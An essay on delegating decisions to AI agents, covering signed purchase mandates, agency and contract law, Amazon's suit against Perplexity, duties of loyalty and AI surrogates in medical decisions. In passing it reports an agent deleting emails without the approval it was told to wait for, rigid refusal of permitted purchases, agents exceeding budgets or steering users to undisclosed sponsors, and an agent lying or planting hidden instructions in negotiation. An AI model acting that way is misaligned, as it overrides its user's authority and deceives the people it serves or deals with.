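Suppose someone signs a mandate for two concert tickets at up to $100 each and goes to bed. When sales open at midnight, the agent buys two at $95. The seats turn out to be behind a pillar, and the buyer disputes the charge.

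The signed records would show that the buyer authorized two tickets to this concert at up to $100, that the agent kept to those terms, and that nobody altered the terms later. If the agent had paid $130, they would show that it had exceeded its authority. If the seller had sent tickets for a different night, the cart would show the mismatch. Without a mandate, the buyer and the company behind the agent might disagree about what the buyer typed. The law would still determine who bears the loss.

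The records can't show that the buyer would have accepted seats behind a pillar, because nobody mentioned pillars. They also can't show whether the agent ignored better seats at $90, since the mandate covers the purchase and not the search. Even a cart the user signed in person can't show whether they read it. A signature may be all a bank needs to settle a claim, but a tenant who approved a lease without reading it would also have a complete record of consent, despite not knowing the terms.

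A mandate signed in advance has one clear advantage over a stream of approval requests. People write it once, before there is an attractive offer or a deadline, and can give it their full attention. In the earlier calculation, they would spend the half hour on one document instead of 18 seconds on each of a hundred questions. But they have to foresee what might go wrong.

A mandate also works only where sellers accept agents. Constantin reports that Amazon stops AI agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines said in November it would block them from booking tickets. A traveller who authorizes any flight under $300 may therefore get the cheapest one from an airline that allows agents and never learn that United had a better one. Fraud systems can also wrongly flag an agent's purchase as theft and cancel it.

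### Flour at $10.01

Even a clear limit can produce a result that the person who set it wouldn't want. Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral tested this in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, which MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI* summarizes. They asked people and AI models to imagine being told to spend $10 or less on flour for a friend's birthday cake, then finding that the flour costs $10.01.

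Ninety-two percent of the people said they would buy it. Across thousands of attempts, the AI models almost never did and gave the price as their reason, though saving one cent was not worth leaving a friend without a birthday cake.

The models' answer is defensible, though. An agent spends somebody else's money, and a limit does little if the agent can waive it whenever the excess looks small. Ju gives the example of Walmart, for which an extra cent on every item from its suppliers would add up. On ten million items, it comes to $100,000. People who buy the flour are also saying what they would do themselves, and some of them might object if an agent took the same liberty with their account.

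The researchers made the models more flexible by showing them what people had decided and why. The models then bought the flour, with comments such as "It's only a penny more", and became more flexible in other areas, including hiring, lending and university admissions. A shopper would be glad of the flour, but an applicant who missed a university's threshold by one point could fairly complain if the next applicant got an exception and they didn't.

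Flexibility only moves the cut-off. If an agent accepts flour at $10.01, it still needs some higher price at which it refuses, perhaps $10.50, and flour at $10.51 then raises the same problem. A seller who learned how much agents will tolerate could also charge exactly that much. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that some agents paid more when sellers knew their budget.

That paper also found the opposite fault, in which agents exceeded their budgets in up to 12% of cases. The results may differ because the flour test was a single choice with the limit and the price side by side, while the agents in the other study had to remember a limit through a long negotiation. Someone who relies on an agent has to worry about both faults, because an agent may follow a written limit too rigidly in a simple purchase and still exceed it in a complicated one.

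A better mandate would separate two things that people mean by a limit. Sometimes $1,400 is all a tenant can afford, and sometimes it's a round number they typed because the form asked for one. The tenant could instead let the agent sign for up to $1,400 without asking, and set a maximum of $1,450, which a separate program could enforce. The agent would have to ask only about flats priced between the two. For flour, most people would be happy to set the lower figure at $11 and skip the question.

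Two figures still can't handle exceptions unrelated to price. Suppose the agent may rent only flats that allow cats, and the cat dies. A friend would realize that the condition no longer serves any purpose. An agent with a signed mandate should probably keep to it and ask the tenant, who may be planning to get another cat.

### What people want to keep for themselves

The products leave users to decide how much to hand over, so it matters what users want. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey described 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, so about 58 people rated each task.

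People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional matters. Those who trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought they would lose some personal fulfilment wanted less. These are associations, so they don't show whether using AI for a task makes people more comfortable with it or whether people who are already comfortable are more likely to try it.

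When people answered in their own words, they often preferred what Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy", in which the agent could do much of the work while the person stayed involved, monitored it or had the final say. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation has four parts that people can settle separately: who carries out the task, how closely the person and agent work together, who leads, and who has the authority to decide. A tenant might let an agent lead the search and write all the messages, but decide personally whether to sign the lease.

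People's willingness to delegate doesn't match the risks well. They were relatively willing to delegate communication, but nobody can undo an email to an outsider. In Yang's experiment, most people sent a letter that an assistant had quietly changed. A message can commit someone as firmly as a payment, but an agent that asks before paying may not ask before writing "we'll take it" to a landlord.

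Bounded autonomy also describes quite different products. A dot that asks before each booking leaves the final say with its user, and in a sense so does an agent acting on a mandate its user signed a week earlier. The survey covered imagined tasks, and participants who wanted the final say may not want to answer forty approval requests in a day.

People who can't review everything might hope that a good model would recognise an important decision and give it back to them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tests this as part of a set of simulated conversations that measure how well AI assistants support human agency. It covers six kinds of behaviour, including leaving important decisions to the user, asking clarifying questions when a request is unclear, and not manipulating the user's values.

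The assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of values. More capable models weren't consistently more supportive. AI systems wrote the users' messages and graded the replies, which made a large test possible but makes the scores partly depend on what another model classified as an important decision. The test covered models from 2025 and conversations in which nothing was for sale. An assistant that tells a user to think hard about a job offer might still accept a landlord's terms if its task is to close the deal.

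Given these results, people have little reason to rely on the model to decide which choices belong to them. OpenAI lets users of dots write Custom Rules for what a dot may do, and Grok Bot has its list of actions that always need approval. A tenant who adds "anything that commits me to a lease, including messages" has decided for themselves which choices to keep, and that rule will trigger very few approval requests.

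## Whom the agent serves under agency law

A tenant who makes the final decision on a lease still leaves hundreds of smaller decisions to an AI agent. People who hire a broker also delegate smaller decisions, and they rely partly on the law, which requires the broker to work for them even when they aren't watching.

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should represent people in negotiations. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarizes the report for the Swedish business site Realtid. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. The agents might haggle over a product, argue with customer service or ask for a better salary. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account relies on unnamed sources.

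One of them said Anthropic had explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's assignment and rules. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. Like Google's signed mandates, the document would be evidence of what the user had authorized. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how wary it should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid".

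### What a human representative owes

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) analyses AI agents using agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. American judges often take these rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary published in 2006. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the representative must put the principal's interests first. A broker who looks for a flat for a tenant would owe the tenant five main duties.

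| Duty | What it means for the broker |
|---|---|
| Authority | Signs a lease only if the tenant has allowed it |
| Obedience | Skips buildings that ban cats if the tenant said to |
| Loyalty | Takes no secret payment from a landlord |
| Care | Reads the lease as closely as a competent broker would |
| Disclosure | Passes on the landlord's hint that the rent could come down |

A representative has actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. This can leave a lot to judgment. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user hasn't said which websites are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may hire other agents. A human representative would settle some of these questions by following the customs of the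 trade and ask the user about the rest.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes an AI agent that failed even with clear instructions. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta asked an agent built on OpenClaw, a free open-source program, to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them without her approval. A human assistant who did this would have exceeded their authority and disobeyed an instruction, and would owe her compensation for any loss. OpenClaw owed her nothing, because only a person can legally be an agent. The Restatement's commentary classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The five duties therefore bind nobody when an AI agent does the work, unless the law places them on a company.

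The rules for lawyers also answer part of Anthropic's question about the other side. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer negotiates but the client decides whether to settle. Lawyers may not lie to the other side about a material fact, but the rules' commentary doesn't normally treat what a lawyer says about the terms a client would accept as a statement of fact. The tenant's lawyer could say that $1,400 is too much, even if the tenant would pay $1,450, but could not invent a cheaper offer from another landlord. An AI agent like the one in Project Deal that claimed to be moving house would need to learn this distinction before negotiating a lease.

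### A fridge that doesn't fit

Suppose the tenant has moved in and has a 24-inch gap for a fridge. They tell a shopping agent to buy one that fits, for up to $900. The agent misreads a product page and orders a 30-inch fridge for $850. The shop's software accepts the order, and no human on either side looks at it.

The tenant has very probably bought the fridge. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person's review, so the definition covers language models as well as the ordering systems of 1999. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

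In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed the software's actions. Unless the parties have agreed on another rule, the law attributes each action to whoever used the software to perform it.

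Neither text makes the contract depend on whether the software followed its user's instructions, though this would matter with a human buyer. If the tenant sent a friend to buy a 24-inch fridge, the friend would have no actual authority to buy a 30-inch one. The shop could still hold the tenant to the deal if the tenant had led it to believe the friend could buy any fridge, because the friend would then have apparent authority. Otherwise, the tenant could refuse the fridge, and the friend would be liable to the shop for claiming authority they didn't have.

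If an AI agent is only an instrument, anything it buys counts as the tenant's own purchase, and the tenant loses this defence. The tenant may therefore be worse off with software than with a careless friend. A court might apply the rules on authority by analogy, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit said in August 2026 that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

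Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual cancel a mistaken order made through the other party's software if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

| Mistake | Can the tenant cancel under section 10? |
|---|---|
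| The tenant orders 11 fridges instead of one on the shop's site, which offers no way to correct the order | Yes, if they meet the conditions |
| The tenant makes the same slip but the site shows a page for checking the order | No |
| The tenant types "42 inches" instead of "24 inches" to their own agent | Probably not, because they made the error with their own software |
| The agent misreads the width | Probably not, because the tenant made no error |

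The drafters were thinking of a person dealing with a machine, and the section works poorly when that person also uses a machine. The section leaves all other errors to the general law of mistake. Under that law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. UNCITRAL's model law has a comparable rule for software that does something its user couldn't reasonably have expected. The other party can't rely on the action if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

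These rules would help if the agent had ordered 85 fridges for a one-bedroom flat, but they won't help with one fridge of an ordinary size, because the shop didn't know how wide the gap for it was.

Even when an order is for 85 fridges, somebody has to decide what the shop "knew" if only its software saw the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Most of the judges asked what the program's author had known or believed when he wrote it. He hadn't expected other traders to buy or sell by mistake at such prices, so the contracts stood. One judge dissented, arguing that any honest trader who saw the prices would have recognized a serious error at once. A similar ruling on the fridge order would favour shops whose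 programmers had never thought about absurd orders.

Consumers in the EU have a simpler remedy, because they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, no matter who made the mistake. The right doesn't cover leases or hotel bookings for particular dates. American shoppers have no general equivalent and depend on the shop's returns policy.

### Who pays for the return

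If the shop takes the fridge back for a 20% fee, somebody has to pay $170. The tenant might first ask the card company to cover it. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but a charge is unauthorized only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The tenant gave the agent the card and told it to buy a fridge.

*The Agentic Shift*, Trusted Agents' newsletter for legal managers, relays an argument that the card networks' systems aren't ready for disputes over purchases made by AI agents. They have no clear category for an agent that misunderstood its user, and the usual evidence about a buyer's browser and location doesn't exist when the buyer is software. The newsletter gives no figures on how disputes have ended, so it doesn't show how often customers lose.

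The tenant has a stronger moral claim against the company that provides the agent, because the tenant gave a clear instruction and the software got it wrong. Whether the tenant has a legal claim depends on the company's terms and on negligence law, which courts have barely begun to apply to these products.

Authorities have been clearer about companies that use AI on their own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. LeapRate's *FCA AI Agent Statement* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also holds the firms it regulates accountable for the AI agents they use. In the fridge example, though, the shop's software worked perfectly, and the tenant brought the faulty agent.

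A good practical argument for making the provider pay is that it sees the same error across many customers and can correct it, while the tenant can do little except read product pages, which is the work they delegated. If one purchase in 200 went wrong at a cost of $170, the provider could cover the losses with 85 cents per purchase. However, automatic compensation would give users less reason to mention the width of the gap.

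### Why pay, supervision and punishment may not work

The law helps keep a human representative honest, and so can clients, who can pay for good results, supervise the work, and sue or dismiss someone who does it badly. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents, because the agents operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

A tenant could give a broker an incentive to try harder by promising them 10% of any savings on the rent. A language model has no use for a bonus, and its behavior is shaped by its training and instructions. The tenant controls only a few sentences of those instructions.

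The speed at which agents work makes them harder to supervise. A broker might make a dozen calls in a week, and a client could ask about each one. In the simulated restaurant market, agents running on Gemini sent more than 110 messages for a single customer, and a full record of them wouldn't show why an agent chose one restaurant over another. Software can supervise an agent, as it does for OpenAI's coding agent, but then somebody has to check that software. OpenAI's reviewing software caught most of the planted dangers in tests, which suggests that Kolt's phrase "might not be effective" is about right for supervision and that a stronger claim would go too far.

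Punishment works on brokers because they fear losing their licence and savings. Software has neither, which is a strong reason not to hold it responsible. It is a weaker reason not to sue the provider, because the provider has plenty to lose. But a lawsuit requires a victim who knows that something went wrong, and the seller of the folding bike in Project Deal would never have known.

Kolt concludes that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make agents' activity visible and to assign liability. Licensing could be part of that infrastructure. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a sequel to Project Deal in which employees' agents traded books. According to Colliander, its researchers point out that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that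 AI agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

Project Swap included a test of that kind. Participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat with each person, an agent ranked the same books on that person's behalf. Agent and person agreed on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and taste in books is hard to guess, but that level of agreement would be a poor basis for choosing someone's home. Anthropic also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their people, and less because of how they traded.

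A certificate could show that an agent bargains competently, but not that it understands a particular tenant. That understanding would have to be tested each time someone delegates. For instance, the tenant could rank five flats, compare the agent's ranking, and correct the agent before giving it authority to sign.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

An agent can understand its user well and still serve someone else. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar distinguish "platform agents", which the big internet companies control, from "agent advocates", which answer to their users. They expect platform agents to increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave a platform. To give people an alternative, they want broad access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and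 rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

Amazon runs an agent of the first sort. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys things from other shops' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a customer's full shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising deals affect the recommendations. They object that Amazon has a motive to steer customers and that customers have no way to check whether it does, though they don't claim to have caught the agent steering anyone.

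In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. They expect advertisers to become more interested in agents as people look at fewer web pages. A restaurant that used to pay for a banner ad might instead pay to influence the agent that chooses where its user eats.

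Language models do seem easy to influence in this way. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes research at the University of Washington and Princeton on how models behave when the company deploying them has advertising interests. In most cases the models nudged users towards sponsored products, even when an identical alternative cost half as much. They also failed to disclose the sponsorship and recommended sponsored payday loans. The researchers introduced the commercial interests themselves, so the results show what a company could get a model to do, but not how many products on the market do it.

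Owens and Law's other main example is weaker. Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. Owens and Law attribute the whole difference to Sparky. But somebody planning a party is more likely to ask for help and also buys more food, so part of the gap would exist even if Sparky had no influence.

Many agents fall between the two types. OpenAI doesn't own a supermarket, so it has no house brand for its dots to promote, but it has announced advertising in ChatGPT. People can also install OpenClaw, which has no company behind it, but they then have nobody to complain to if it deletes their email.

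### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Agents that serve only their users are of little use if shops can turn them away. Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI search company, is the main test so far of whether they can. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It said the assistant had entered its store without permission, disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

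Amazon had a helpful precedent in its case against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit let a platform revoke another company's access even though users had voluntarily given that company their passwords. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case went on, after finding strong evidence of unauthorized access.

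The Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on August 4, 2026. The judges decided that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person", according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The underlying lawsuit was still going on in November.

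Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, treats the dispute as a contest over what shoppers get to see. Amazon mixes sponsored products into its search results but labels them in small type, so shoppers can scroll past them. When an agent does the shopping, its user sees no such labels and can't tell whether a seller paid for a place on the agent's short list. Perplexity's victory lets users avoid Amazon's influence on their choices, but it doesn't protect them from Perplexity's.

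The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might be able to sue them.

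The tenant with the oversized fridge has the same problem. Treating the agent as the user's tool protects the user's right to bring it along, but it also makes the agent's mistakes look like the user's own.

Goldman also expects courts to examine how much a provider does for its users, since at some undefined point the provider, rather than the user, becomes the one acting. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Comet's users reach Amazon through the browser on their own computers. OpenAI's dots have a browser in the cloud, so OpenAI's machines would contact the shop, and a court could easily reach a different result.

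### A duty of loyalty for providers

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to treat the companies behind consumer agents as fiduciaries, especially in areas such as finance and health care. Within the task a user has delegated, a company would have to act in the user's best interests and disclose any conflicts of interest. The duty would apply to both the developer that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to the public.

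They argue that disclosing conflicts isn't enough. A warning helps people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they dislike the terms. Someone who hires an agent because they are overloaded will struggle to study its provider's advertising contracts. A duty of loyalty puts that work on the company, which knows who pays it.

Current American law covers this only in part. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its best-known AI cases concerned exaggerated advertising, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". An agent that quietly favours a sponsor may never make a false claim. The FTC's guidelines also require people who endorse a product to disclose their connections to the seller, but it is unclear how they would apply to an agent that buys the product without recommending it. Laws on automated "consequential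 decisions", such as the one Colorado rewrote in May 2026, mostly protect people whom others make decisions about, such as job applicants, rather than people who use an agent to act for them.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would go further by requiring providers to register with the FTC and banning behaviour that benefits a provider at its user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

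One objection is that loyalty is too vague to enforce. Owens and Law illustrate the duty with an agent that must find the cheapest flight that meets a traveller's criteria, whatever commission another airline offers, but few choices are that simple. In Kireyev's hotel test, bookings by two models with no sponsor differed by $146 a night, so an expensive booking doesn't prove disloyalty. Owens and Law answer that if companies can't make their agents loyal, that is a reason not to release them. But the same argument would rule out human brokers, since no one can guarantee their motives either.

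Agency law takes a better approach by regulating conduct. A broker who takes a secret payment from the other side breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client gets a fair deal, so no one has to work out what the best deal was. A regulator could apply the same rule to AI providers by inspecting their contracts for such payments. It could also give an AI agent the same decision with and without a sponsor and check whether its choice changes.

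A ban on secret payments would not protect people from incompetent agents. The weaker agents in Project Deal had no sponsors and still got worse prices. To cover incompetence, the law would have to add a duty of care, and somebody would have to decide how good an agent needs to be.

### Commissions, open software and clients on both sides

Companies that earn their money from commissions or advertising would lose some of it under a duty of loyalty. They could charge users more instead, but people who can't afford the subscription might then get a weaker agent or none. However, agency law lets a principal consent to a conflict once they know the important facts. Many American home buyers have accepted brokers who earn a percentage of the price. At 2.5%, such a broker gains $250 when the client pays $10,000 more. An AI provider could likewise ask its users to accept commissions, but if the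 request appears in the middle of a long set of terms, most will agree without reading it. Asking separately about each source of commission would be more honest, as long as there are few sources.

It is also unclear who should owe the duty of loyalty when several companies contribute to one agent. Suppose a travel app uses OpenAI's model and takes money from a hotel chain. OpenAI may not know about the payment, so holding it liable for the app's disloyalty would be harsh. The duty makes more sense if each company is responsible for the conflicts of interest it creates or could have discovered.

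A person who runs OpenClaw at home may have no company to hold responsible. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares such agents to trustees, whose duty applies all the time, not only when someone gives them an instruction. The comparison fits how the software works, since it has standing access to its user's accounts and wide discretion. But the law can hold a trustee to a strict duty because the trustee is a person or a company. With OpenClaw, the user runs the agent, and its volunteer programmers may never learn that the user exists.

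Large providers may have clients on both sides of a deal. Owens and Law say that a real estate agent can't represent buyer and seller at once, since one wants a low price and the other a high one. Many US states allow it if both parties consent, but their interests still conflict. Every agent in Project Deal ran on a Claude model, and if landlords and tenants both hired Claude, Anthropic would owe loyalty to both. It could keep their instructions and reservation values apart, much as a law firm separates the teams working for two clients. It would also have to avoid training its models in a way that favours whichever side pays more.

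Loyalty to clients can also harm the people they deal with. RealPage sold software that landlords used to set rents. Nobody suggests that it betrayed the landlords, but the US Justice Department sued because it believed the software helped them coordinate at their tenants' expense. Manchon reports that the settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from feeding competitors' current private data into its models. A duty of loyalty would not protect those tenants, so competition law must supplement it.

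In a single negotiation, a loyal agent may lie or plant hidden instructions to extract the other side's secrets, as one entry in the MIT competition did. The law doesn't excuse a human representative who commits fraud out of loyalty, and it can hold the client liable too. Banning such tactics might lose clients some good deals, though Project Swap suggests that clients give up little when their agents behave decently. Half of its agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half tried to get everyone a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and that replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with a stronger one made six times as much difference. A tenant buying an $850 fridge might lose more by using a cheap model than by letting the agent be polite to the shop.

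## Personal and medical decisions made with or for someone

A tenant who overpays for a fridge can be reimbursed, but mistakes in many personal decisions can't be repaired with money. If an AI system helps someone end a relationship, or helps a family decide whether a relative stays on a feeding tube, the decision needs to fit that person's values, and no price can show whether it does.

### Commitments that people won't trade

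Chen's MIT master's thesis, *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations* (2025), studied how AI negotiators handle "sacred" values, the moral principles a person refuses to bargain over, as opposed to "mundane" interests such as price. Chen used a collection of language model prompts that had already been run in simulated two-party negotiations, counted the outcomes, and judged the negotiations by standards drawn from Kant's ethics, including transparency and consent. The bots excelled at trading mundane interests, but when beliefs and values were involved, they tended to oversimplify the moral reasoning or obscure cultural considerations.

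An agent that trades well could go wrong here. Suppose a Jewish tenant wants to fix a mezuzah, a small case containing verses from the Torah, to the doorpost, and the landlord allows nothing on outside doors. An agent that scores every term, as the rental experiment did, might assign the mezuzah 60 points and then trade it for a rent reduction worth 80. The tenant would gain 20 points by this scoring, but would never have agreed to the exchange. If the mezuzah were assigned 500 points, the agent would still trade it for a large enough concession. The agent has to treat the mezuzah as a condition that every lease must meet, and bargain over the rest.

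That works only if the agent knows about the commitment, and people don't always mention what they take for granted. They also sometimes call a term non-negotiable as a bargaining tactic. Disputes are harder when both sides have such a commitment, for example when one sibling's faith requires a burial and the other promised their mother a cremation. No agreement can then satisfy both, and offering money may only cause offence. Chen recommends that humans check what the AI does in such negotiations and that developers add technical safeguards for important values.

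The thesis provides little evidence for anything beyond this warning. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, so some of the failures may come from prompts that told the bots to get the best deal. Simulated negotiators also have no faith or family to betray. The simulations can show that a bot oversimplified a moral argument, but not how often this would happen to real clients or how much they would mind.

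### Messages that "weren't me"

An AI system can also displace someone's values when there is no one to negotiate with. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. This definition can be applied, for example, to someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

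| What the AI distorts | In the forest example | Severe potential for distortion | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI convinces the person that the forest is only scrubland | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The person feels pressed to put economic needs above the forest | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The AI drafts a public comment that doesn't reflect the person's position | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

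A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for distortion. The last column counts conversations in which people, for example, appeared to have acted on a false belief or said they regretted what they had done. It includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for distortion. The real numbers are probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot later.

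Claude models rated the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate. The differences between topics are large enough to remain despite this imprecision. The potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development.

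In the most troubling cases, people sent partners, relatives or former partners a message that Claude had written or coached them to write, then came back upset. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition."

These people asked for the message, could read it, and chose to send it, so the final decision was still theirs. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting". Asking for their approval would have added nothing, because they approved the message by sending it. Claude also hadn't quietly changed their instructions, as the assistant in Yang's experiment did. But they had already handed over the work of figuring out what they felt and wanted to say, and making the final decision didn't give that back to them.

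Regret alone doesn't show that the AI was to blame. People also regret messages they wrote themselves or let a friend talk them into, and the study has no figures on those for comparison.

The team also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were below average where people seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that went against their values. Anthropic interprets this as a gap between how people see such exchanges at the time and how they experience them later. But the study compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone over time. The researchers also used expressions of regret to identify many of the conversations in the lower-rated group, so its low ratings are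 unsurprising.

People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Like the seller of the folding bike in Project Deal, they were satisfied because they didn't know what was wrong.

This is a problem for companies that train models on what users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to get an assistant to take over. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. So this kind of training doesn't seem to cause the problem, but it doesn't remove it either.

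An assistant could instead coach people through personal messages by asking what they want the other person to understand and commenting on their draft. This would be worse for some people, such as those writing in a second language, who may express their feelings more faithfully by correcting a good draft from the assistant than by struggling to write their own.

### A patient who can't be asked

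*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a woman who, unlike the people who regretted their messages, could not communicate for herself. S, aged 26, collapsed at home with a cardiac arrest, and the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and dependent on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

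In many countries, when a patient cannot decide for herself, the person who decides for her, called a surrogate, is supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the factual question of what the patient would choose in these circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that others should do what she would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the main alternative, the best-interests standard, which favours whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being.

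People can avoid the guesswork by writing an advance directive, a document that sets out the treatment they would want. Most never do, and many directives don't cover the situation that arises.

Relatives often guess wrong about which treatment a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. Earp and colleagues say surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. How good 68% is depends on how much people agree about the treatment. If 65% of people would want it, someone who knew nothing about the patient could always answer yes and be right 65% of the time.

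Surrogates can misjudge what a patient would want because they bring in their own values or because the patient has changed their mind. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even a relative who remembers a conversation perfectly may not know what the patient wants now. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing.

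### From survey averages to a model of one person

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program called the Patient Preference Predictor to help with treatment decisions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences and estimate what a new patient would probably want.

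Suppose 75% of women like S say they would refuse long-term tube feeding in a vegetative state. The program would report a 75% chance of refusal for S and for every other woman with her characteristics, including the quarter who would want the feeding to continue.

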